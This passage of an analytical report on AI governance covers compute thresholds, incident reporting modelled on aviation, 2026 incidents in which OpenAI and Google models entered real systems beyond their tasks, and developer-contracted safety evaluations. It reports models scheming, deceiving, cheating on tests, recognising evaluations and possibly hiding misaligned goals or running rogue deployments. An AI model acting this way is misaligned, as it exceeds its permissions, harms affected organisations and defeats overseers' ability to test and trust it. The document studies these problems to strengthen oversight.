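Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that the link between compute and capability was becoming less predictable and that smaller models often outperformed larger ones. She also found no clear scientific justification for either the 10²⁵ or the 10²⁶ threshold. Erben and colleagues respond to her at length and accept much of this. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute every year. Models can also become more capable by using more compute when they answer a question, which doesn't add to their training compute.

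Techniques applied after the initial training can improve a model with little extra compute, which further weakens the link between training compute and capability. One such technique trains a model on preferences between pairs of answers. Erben and colleagues calculate that it took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a model based on Llama 3.1 405B, or roughly 1/80,000 of the original model's training compute. It raised the average score on a set of tests only from 58.2 to 61.2, but a small average gain can conceal a large improvement in one dangerous skill.

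Their main reply is that a threshold does not have to measure capability exactly. They would use it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which regulators would then examine more closely. An earlier paper by Heim and Leonie Koessler, also called *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), likewise treats the threshold as an initial filter. On this view, better algorithms are less of a problem, because developers have tended to use the savings to train larger models, and the leading companies still do the biggest training runs.

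However, a compute threshold only works as a filter if regulators keep raising it. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, or tenfold in about a year and a half. Erben and colleagues estimated that 10²⁵ FLOP costs only about $7 million. Their forecasts for the number of models above that level between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. They recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, but the Commission's guidelines kept it at 10²⁵.

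Another reply is that the alternatives are worse. A threshold based on cost would need adjusting as computing gets cheaper, and companies could argue over which salaries and experiments to include. Benchmarks measure capability more directly, but developers can run them only after training and can make a model score badly on purpose. These are good reasons to keep compute as an early warning, but they don't make it a good measure of risk.

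Erben and colleagues concede that compute thresholds would fail if developers stopped building larger models and instead improved existing ones with techniques that need little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025, but the growth figures they cited ended in 2024, and they noted that DeepSeek had already used about 20% of its R1 model's compute on training after the initial phase. A weaker link between compute and capability would also make it harder to catch false figures by inferring a model's compute from its benchmark results.

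As a partial remedy, the AI Act lets the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or its reach, even if its compute is below the threshold. To do so, the Commission needs to know what the model can do, and someone has to test the model to find that out because it can't be determined from a compute figure.

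## Reporting incidents in aviation and in AI

An auditor can recalculate a training compute figure from logs and bills, but an incident is harder to check because the company may be the only one that knows it happened. Aviation has the same problem with errors that do not end in a crash. The United States relies on one institution to collect confidential reports of errors and near misses and another to investigate accidents, both outside the aviation regulator, the FAA.

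### Confidential reports to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, mostly with FAA money.

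Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter for details. They then remove names and other identifying information, and return the part of the form with the reporter's name on it as a receipt. If a report reveals an immediate hazard, such as a misleading chart, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. NASA also publishes many of the reports in a searchable database.

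FAA rules forbid the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who sent NASA a report within ten days still usually avoids a fine or suspension, provided that the violation was not deliberate, did not show a lack of competence, and was the pilot's first in five years. The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record. These protections reduce the loss from honesty (p × V) in the truthful-reporting inequality, rather than raising the penalty for silence.

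NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but nobody can use them to calculate how often errors occur. Reporting is voluntary, and the protection gives pilots who have broken a rule more reason to file than pilots who have only seen something worrying. NASA does not verify most reports, and once it has removed the names, nobody can ask the reporter follow-up questions.

NASA surveyed more than 20,000 pilots between 2001 and 2004 to measure what voluntary reports miss. According to the Associated Press, the survey found at least twice as many bird strikes, near collisions and runway incidents as other government monitoring did. The National Research Council later criticised the survey's methods, so the true gap is uncertain. Although NASA has no power over the airlines, it at first refused to release the results, partly because they might hurt the airlines' business.

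Collecting reports also does little good if nobody acts on them. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near a Washington airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found records of 15,214 times since late 2021 that planes and helicopters had come close to each other there.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

Those investigators worked for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Congress created the NTSB in 1967 and at first placed it within the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. This was awkward because the NTSB might have to blame the FAA for an accident. In 1972, after a cargo door came off a DC-10 in flight, the NTSB recommended design changes, but the FAA left them to the manufacturer instead of ordering them. Two years later, another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing 346 people. Congress made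 the NTSB fully independent in 1975, reasoning that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" from any other agency.

The president nominates the NTSB's five members, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Airlines and other operators must notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of certain dangerous events in which nobody was hurt, such as a fire in flight. They must also preserve the wreckage and recordings. The NTSB can enter the site and demand records.

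The NTSB is small and relies on the companies' knowledge. It invites the airline, the manufacturer and others to join an investigation as "parties", and the FAA takes part by right. Parties send engineers and pilots, but may not send lawyers or insurers. These specialists work in groups led by NTSB staff and help establish the facts. They do not take part in the analysis. A party may propose conclusions in writing, but the board members decide the probable cause, usually by a vote. The NTSB publishes its report and much of the evidence.

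Companies accept these terms partly because they would otherwise have no influence on the investigation, and partly because courts cannot admit the NTSB's conclusions in lawsuits for damages. If a party breaks the rules, the NTSB can exclude it. In June 2024, after Boeing gave journalists unpublished details of the investigation into the panel that blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation.

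This system has weaknesses too. *Safety in the Skies*, a RAND study that the NTSB commissioned in the late 1990s, warned that parties facing expensive lawsuits have a conflict of interest and that the NTSB depended too heavily on their expertise. Major investigations often take more than a year. The NTSB cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, and the FAA has sometimes ignored them, as it did with the DC-10.

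### What AI developers must report

The AI laws resemble the rule requiring airlines to notify the NTSB, but none of them creates an investigator separate from the regulator. California's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines.

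| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Largely as in California | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches |
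| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Published | Individual reports exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | Annual reports by the office | No general duty to publish |
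| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer that loses control of a model therefore has nothing to report under that heading if nobody is hurt, unless the model also deceived the developer in the way described in the table. SB 53 mostly requires reports only after harm has occurred, whereas aviation regulators treat near misses as warnings.

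A report to California need only include the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. The state's attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025)). Members of the public can also report incidents, so an affected company or a researcher doesn't have to wait for the developer to report one (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025)).

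An amendment in March 2026 brought New York's law closer to California's, but New York's shorter deadline remains one of the main differences (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). A 72-hour deadline gets information to the state sooner but leaves little time to establish what happened. The EU code deals with this through a brief first report, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

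### Two incidents from 2026

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had told it to research government spending on medicines. In May a Google Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a security test run by Irregular, a contractor. The test was supposed to take place in a simulation, but the simulated target shared its name with a real company, and Irregular had accidentally left internet access open.

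| | OpenAI and the Medicare portal | Google and the Irregular test |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | June 19 (Australian time) | May |
| Developer learned of it | By August 12 | End of July, from Irregular |
| Developer told those affected | September 10 | Google says it told all three companies, but the reports give no date |
| Public learned of it | Later in September | September 18, after a newspaper asked |

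After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began a review of earlier training and testing and found the Medicare intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of messages released in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, which was 54 days after it happened. It waited another 29 days before it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness in the portal on September 15, and took it offline that evening.

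Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice unacceptable. OpenAI attributed the delay after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On September 28, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better.

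If the reporting deadlines had applied from August 12, OpenAI would have had to report by August 15 in New York, by August 17 under the EU code's rule for cybersecurity breaches, and by August 27 under California's SB 53. But on the facts OpenAI has disclosed, the incident probably did not qualify under SB 53, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. It is also doubtful that EU rules covered an unreleased model's intrusion into an Australian website. The leading AI incident laws therefore might not require an AI company to tell anyone that its model has entered a government's health insurance system.

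Even if the deadlines had applied, they would not have shortened the first 54 days, because they start only when the developer discovers the incident or learns of its model's involvement. A developer that monitors its models poorly therefore has longer to report an incident. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff. Such detection would help more than a shorter deadline, but outsiders cannot easily check the claim.

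OpenAI also changed its account of the damage. In its September 10 email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials such as passwords. According to IT-Online, OpenAI's later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, but an agency that relied on the first email could have left compromised credentials in use for more than two weeks.

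The Google case took longer to become public. Google confirmed it on September 18, about seven weeks after Irregular's warning, when The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google argued that the intrusions did not warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm. It compared them to a bug bounty programme, in which companies pay researchers to find security flaws, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). The comparison is weak because companies that offer bug bounties invite people to look for flaws, and these three companies had not.

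Google's defence is better on notification. It had informed the three companies and federal authorities, as Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports, and it said that the model stopped after identifying the systems as real. The people who most needed to know could therefore protect themselves. But other developers and the public also had reason to know, since Irregular had been involved in similar incidents with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google was one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse of this kind.

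SB 53 would probably not have required Google to report these intrusions either. None of the AI incident rules in the table requires a developer to notify the organisation whose systems its model entered, although data protection and cybersecurity laws sometimes do.

### OpenAI's voluntary framework

On September 16, 2026, two days before Google's confirmation, OpenAI published its own rules for disclosing misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of past incidents. Any employee can flag an incident, and the company's safety and alignment teams then investigate. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. It set no deadline for complex ones (Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework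 to report unexpected AI model behaviour*).

The framework covers much more than SB 53 does, including models that hid mistakes from users. But it sets no deadline for complex cases, which include the incidents that matter most to outsiders, those in which OpenAI may need to notify an outside organisation. The Medicare intrusion would probably have counted as one. OpenAI also decides what to investigate and publish, and it can drop the framework at any time.

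OpenAI's record before September gives some reason for doubt. Reuters found that OpenAI officials knew the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring but did not disclose it. OpenAI replied that the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software library RubyGems, only after third parties had made them public, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

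### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, for unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

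California says that is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety and of obstructing the state's investigation. It says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

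OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 cases are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Without a shared definition of losing control, nobody can compare the figure with another company's.

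California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost the two named OpenAI entities $400,000 in total. The sum could be much higher, because courts can count violations by the number of people misled, and the state is also asking for OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than the penalties or the forfeited profits.

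### Other witnesses

When an AI model enters an organisation's systems, that organisation has its own logs and can report the incident without the developer's permission. OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control of its agents in July until Hugging Face told it about the attack. But Services Australia did not report the Medicare intrusion before OpenAI's email arrived, 83 days after the event. An affected organisation also sees only what happened on its own systems, and may prefer not to disclose it. Services Australia's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

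Cloud providers and network operators could help establish when an incident happened. Their records may show that a developer's machines contacted an outside system at a certain time, which would be useful evidence if the developer gave a different date. The records would rarely show what the developer had told the model to do, and an agent doing permitted research can produce similar traffic. A provider may also hesitate to report a large customer. Contractors have the same problem, and Irregular's position was harder because its own mistake had contributed to the incident it had to report.

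Employees may know what the developer intended, when it discovered an incident and whether managers decided to keep quiet. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. These provisions are narrower than NASA's system, which accepts reports about small errors from almost anyone who works in aviation. An engineer who has accidentally left a test connected to the internet has little reason to tell a regulator. A neutral body that removed names and offered limited protection could learn of such mistakes before they caused harm. But confidentiality would be harder to preserve than in aviation, because there are only a few large AI developers and colleagues might recognise an incident even without names.

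Public databases make it easier to compare incidents across companies. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, has collected more than 1,000 cases, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software to find incidents in news reports. Both rely heavily on the press, so they miss incidents that journalists never hear about. A rise in their totals may only mean that journalists have become more interested in AI. If California's account is right, many of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control could not have appeared in any public database.

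## Safety evaluations done under contract with the developer

A careless safety test is harder for outsiders to notice than a model breaking into a website, because the test has no victim and often only the developer and the evaluator know how it went. Until mid-2026, developers arranged most outside testing of unreleased models by inviting an evaluator and agreeing on time, access and secrecy in a private contract. The developer usually read the evaluator's text before publication. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom required developers to invite outside evaluators.

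### Days, access and permission to publish

Evaluators often had only days to work. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio's four business days with OpenAI's Astra were therefore not unusual. METR had more time in 2025, with three weeks for OpenAI's o3 and four for GPT-5. Charnock and colleagues argue that in three weeks or less, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses with existing tests but usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

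Short deadlines weaken evaluations more as models get better at recognising tests. Apollo received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026, less than two weeks before Anthropic released the model. According to Anthropic's system card, the model's output often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Apollo decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment (whether its goals match its developer's intentions) without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment. Apollo was honest to withhold one, and Anthropic openly reported the decision, but Anthropic still released the model on schedule.

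A developer can also publish an evaluator's unfavorable findings. In 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic published the advice in its system card and said later training had largely fixed the problem.

Government institutes have had unusually deep access to some safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), several versions of the filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and explained the filters' design and known weaknesses. Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither needs a developer's fees. But they too relied on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models.

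Developers had the most influence through their control over publication. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5 before publication. METR disclosed this and said that the condition had not applied to its other reports. In November 2025, OpenAI said that it reviews outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Factual accuracy is a broad ground for review because a developer and an evaluator can disagree about the facts.

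Evaluators have good reasons to keep some details secret. According to UK AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for as much transparency as possible but accepts "selective disclosure". Under this approach, an evaluator would explain the purpose and method of a test but withhold dangerous biological or cyber material and ways to get around safeguards. Under a contract, however, the developer has a large say in which details count as sensitive, and it may see embarrassing results as sensitive.

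### METR's reviews of two Anthropic risk reports

METR has twice described in detail how such a contract worked. Anthropic had argued in written reports that its models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It asked METR to check the argument and comment publicly on it.

| | October 2025 review | March 2026 review |
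|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Time from first draft to published review | 69 days | 29 days |
| Confidential evidence | Unredacted report, draft internal review, sample test data, written and spoken answers | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions |
| Significant objections remaining | 3 | 6 |
| Changes after Anthropic's publication review | None | One point reworded |
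| View of Anthropic's main conclusion | Agreed | Agreed |

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic filled in a checklist of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. METR could publish the questions but not the answers.

The checklist exposed an error in Anthropic's account of its training. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalized for reasoning about cheating may learn to cheat without writing about it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An evaluator without confidential information would probably not have known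 to ask for those details.

METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers against what its employees believed. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person, who did not substantially contradict the company. One interview is a very small sample, and someone who volunteers through an employer's internal chat may not be the person with the most to reveal. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more compute it had used than for earlier models.

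#### Judging the redactions

Anthropic let METR compare the full reports with the public versions. METR asked whether the stated reason for each cut was true, whether the cut fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the removed text mattered to METR's own disagreements.

In October METR found the redactions justified. Its judgement depended on some of the redacted information about differences between Anthropic's models, so it recommended that Anthropic summarise that information, and Anthropic did so. In March Anthropic labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), one of those four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. METR thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one redacted passage with little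 harm, but it accepted all five redactions overall.

When a developer has the right to redact a report, it is a useful safeguard if someone outside the company has read the missing text and can say whether it changes the conclusion, even though readers still cannot see it. The safeguard covers only the report, though. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published the further information it gave METR in private messages.

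#### What METR disputed

In both reviews, one of METR's main objections was that the models might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. In March METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from these tests, and pointed to misbehaviour they had missed. In its own measurements, METR found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, although it had not looked for cheating in quite the same way both times.

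The other major objection in March was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three of the 16 had first said that this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on the five, whose first answers were inconvenient for their employer.

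METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It said its confidence came partly from the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Both reviews appeared after Anthropic had released the models, so neither could have stopped a release.

METR dropped several objections between its drafts and its final texts. The draft of the October review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones. METR says that Anthropic fixed many of the problems, which is what a review should achieve. Readers had to take this largely on trust in October, but in March METR listed every objection it had dropped since its first version. METR dropped a few other objections because of private explanations from Anthropic, which outsiders cannot judge.

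Anthropic also had a general right to veto the March review, which it did not use. METR says it wants future agreements to allow only redactions. An unused veto can still influence an author who knows about it, and if Anthropic had used it, the public might never have seen METR's objections. But METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if it never appeared.

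Neither review discloses any ties between METR's staff and AI companies. METR promises on its website to disclose in its assessments any conflicts of interest it has not been able to mitigate, so the omission may mean that there were none. A statement that METR had checked, with a list of its staff's former employers, would have been more reassuring. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, which would have been easy to disclose.

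### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

A developer's money can compromise a test before anyone runs it. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems, and Epoch AI kept them unpublished so that developers could not train on them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

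Epoch AI did not publicly acknowledge OpenAI's support for the benchmark until then. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about this support. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the solutions.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that Epoch AI had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors. He also said OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath in developing o3 and had downloaded the problems long after it had finalized the training data. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer,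 believed the score was genuine but said Epoch AI could not vouch for the result until it had run its own test.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But its secret funding and access to the answers still harmed the benchmark, because outsiders could not tell whether everyone had behaved well. Epoch AI had lost what the accountants' code calls independence in appearance, whether or not it had also lost independence in fact.

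Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they agreed to take part. It also withheld the solutions to about 50 problems to compare a model's score on them with its score on the rest. This works somewhat like a backcheck, but with so few problems, only large differences can be detected. If a model can solve 25% of such problems, its score on 50 of them would often vary by chance between about 13% and 37%.

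In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and measured a score of about 10%. The original figure could still be correct, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model with more computing power, and Epoch AI had since changed the set of problems. The difference shows that a headline score means little when the developer chooses the conditions of the test.

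### Who funds the evaluators

Some evaluators accept money from developers. OpenAI says it offers all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the result. That policy rules out paying for a favorable result, but assessors may still be influenced by the hope of being hired again, which Gujarat's pollution auditors also had.

METR depends mostly on donations and takes nothing from AI companies or their employees except free use of the companies' models. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, UK AISI and The Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED. METR also earns some income from a small contract with the EU's AI Office.

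METR announced in August 2026 that donors had committed about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. That would pay for about 70 audits at Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate of $1 million each. METR could not carry out nearly that many because, as Business Standard reports, it has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money. Barnes warns that the number of people able to evaluate advanced systems independently is not growing fast enough. Developers compete for the same people and can offer them shares.

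Donors can have conflicts of interest too. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR's funding could be traced to Anthropic shares donated by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim but says Protos has not checked it. Forbes had reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake of up to 0.8% of Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle. The stake would be worth more than $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. Bass argues that it helps fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, two philanthropic organisations linked to the couple, and that these support METR.

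Moskovitz replied that the shares bring him no personal benefit, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive said that the shares had not gone to his organisation. METR lists neither organisation among the supporters on its website, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, which can have many donors. Even if Bass is right about the money, he would still have to show that a donor with Anthropic shares could influence METR's verdicts. The objections in METR's reviews are some evidence against such influence.

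The wider concern does not depend on his claim. Redwood Research, a non-profit that joined METR in investigating OpenAI's rogue agents in August 2026, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of such funding depends on two AI companies listing their shares. If so, the donors who pay for scrutiny of AI companies will have more to give when those companies do well. This is a much weaker tie than a fee, since no single report is likely to change a donor's wealth much, but it could matter for a report that threatened to delay a listing.

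### Why refusing fees is not enough

An evaluator with $71 million can rent computing power and hire lawyers, but it cannot buy access to unreleased models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Frontier Risk Report for which METR needed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and confidential information about how the companies used them. If one of the four had refused, METR could not have gotten the same model from a competitor. V can therefore stay large even for an evaluator that refuses fees.

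Evaluators can test released models without permission, but doing so carries its own risks. Deborah Raji, who has worked as an AI auditor, told a 2024 workshop that auditors had little protection against retaliation, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Many speakers there wanted legal "safe harbors" for outside evaluators. These would help evaluators test models already on the market, but would not give them access to a model that only the developer's staff can use.

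So far, developers do not seem to have punished METR for criticism. The Frontier Risk Report concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission. METR has also published weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring. Anthropic still kept asking for reviews, and METR published three more between May and November 2026.

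This record is encouraging, but it doesn't include the hardest case, a critical finding. METR calls an objection "critical" only if it is serious enough to overturn a report's main conclusion, and it did not use that label in its October or March review. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have invited METR back after a critical finding, or whether it would have used its veto. An evaluator may also soften its wording a little each time without noticing, as the agents in the valuation experiments did, and the record would not show it.

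### Minimum conditions and levels of access

Evaluators have tried to replace individual bargaining with common terms. AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. On access, it calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Where relevant, according to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators should receive:

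- the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model
- information about the training process and data
- the developer's own test results
- known weaknesses of the system
- the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further), if users will be able to do so.

A shared standard saves negotiating time and lets an evaluator refuse bad terms without seeming difficult. However, it is voluntary, and people can disagree about what counts as "sufficient". The EU's code of practice is similarly vague in telling developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may follow best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative approach. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each of these three.

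| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions, answers and chains of thought, including versions without safety training or filters | Outline of training data, system prompt, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, and the probabilities behind them | Also test methods and settings for tools | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
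| AL3 | Also the model's internal calculations and full access to its filters | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

The model versions without safety training in AL1 help an evaluator tell whether a model is unable to do something or is refusing to do it. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still be able to, in which case a criminal who gets around its safety training could obtain the instructions.

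The probabilities in AL2 help evaluators detect rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). With the probabilities, the evaluator could calculate the chance of that answer directly. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal.

Developers reasonably object that deeper access puts their secrets at risk, since researchers have shown that the probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can keep the model on their own servers, log what evaluators do and give them only the access they need. They consider AL2 clearly feasible today. AL3 is more speculative, since outside evaluators had not yet tried this kind of access on a closed model when they wrote.

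The matching of levels to the code is their own interpretation, based on what companies had made public. On their reading, the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in less than a week fell far short even of AL1. They also note that longer tests have a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the evaluator examined.

Better access helps an evaluator find problems but may make it harder to report them. If the developer can withdraw access after an unfavorable report, an evaluator with AL3 access has more to lose than one that can only query the model.

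### The industry's view

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include the leading developers, argues that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but not replace it. Internal teams know their systems and development processes best. Outsiders can confirm the company's results, try their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks, for instance in biology or classified subjects.

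METR's experience supports much of this. Anthropic's own staff were needed to establish how training had affected Opus 4's reasoning, but they investigated it properly only because METR asked. The Forum also suggests repeating mainly the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, which would be a sensible way to choose what to backcheck.

The Frontier Model Forum's account of independence is weaker. It recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and describes developers as choosing when to involve them and how deeply. That protects trade secrets, but METR's question about Opus 4's training arose from a broad look at confidential material, which a developer might not have shared if it had decided in advance what was necessary. The Forum even allows sufficiently independent employees to carry out some of the open-ended assessments, which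 would make those assessments first-party. It also wants sustainable funding for outside assessors but does not say who should provide it.

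## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident

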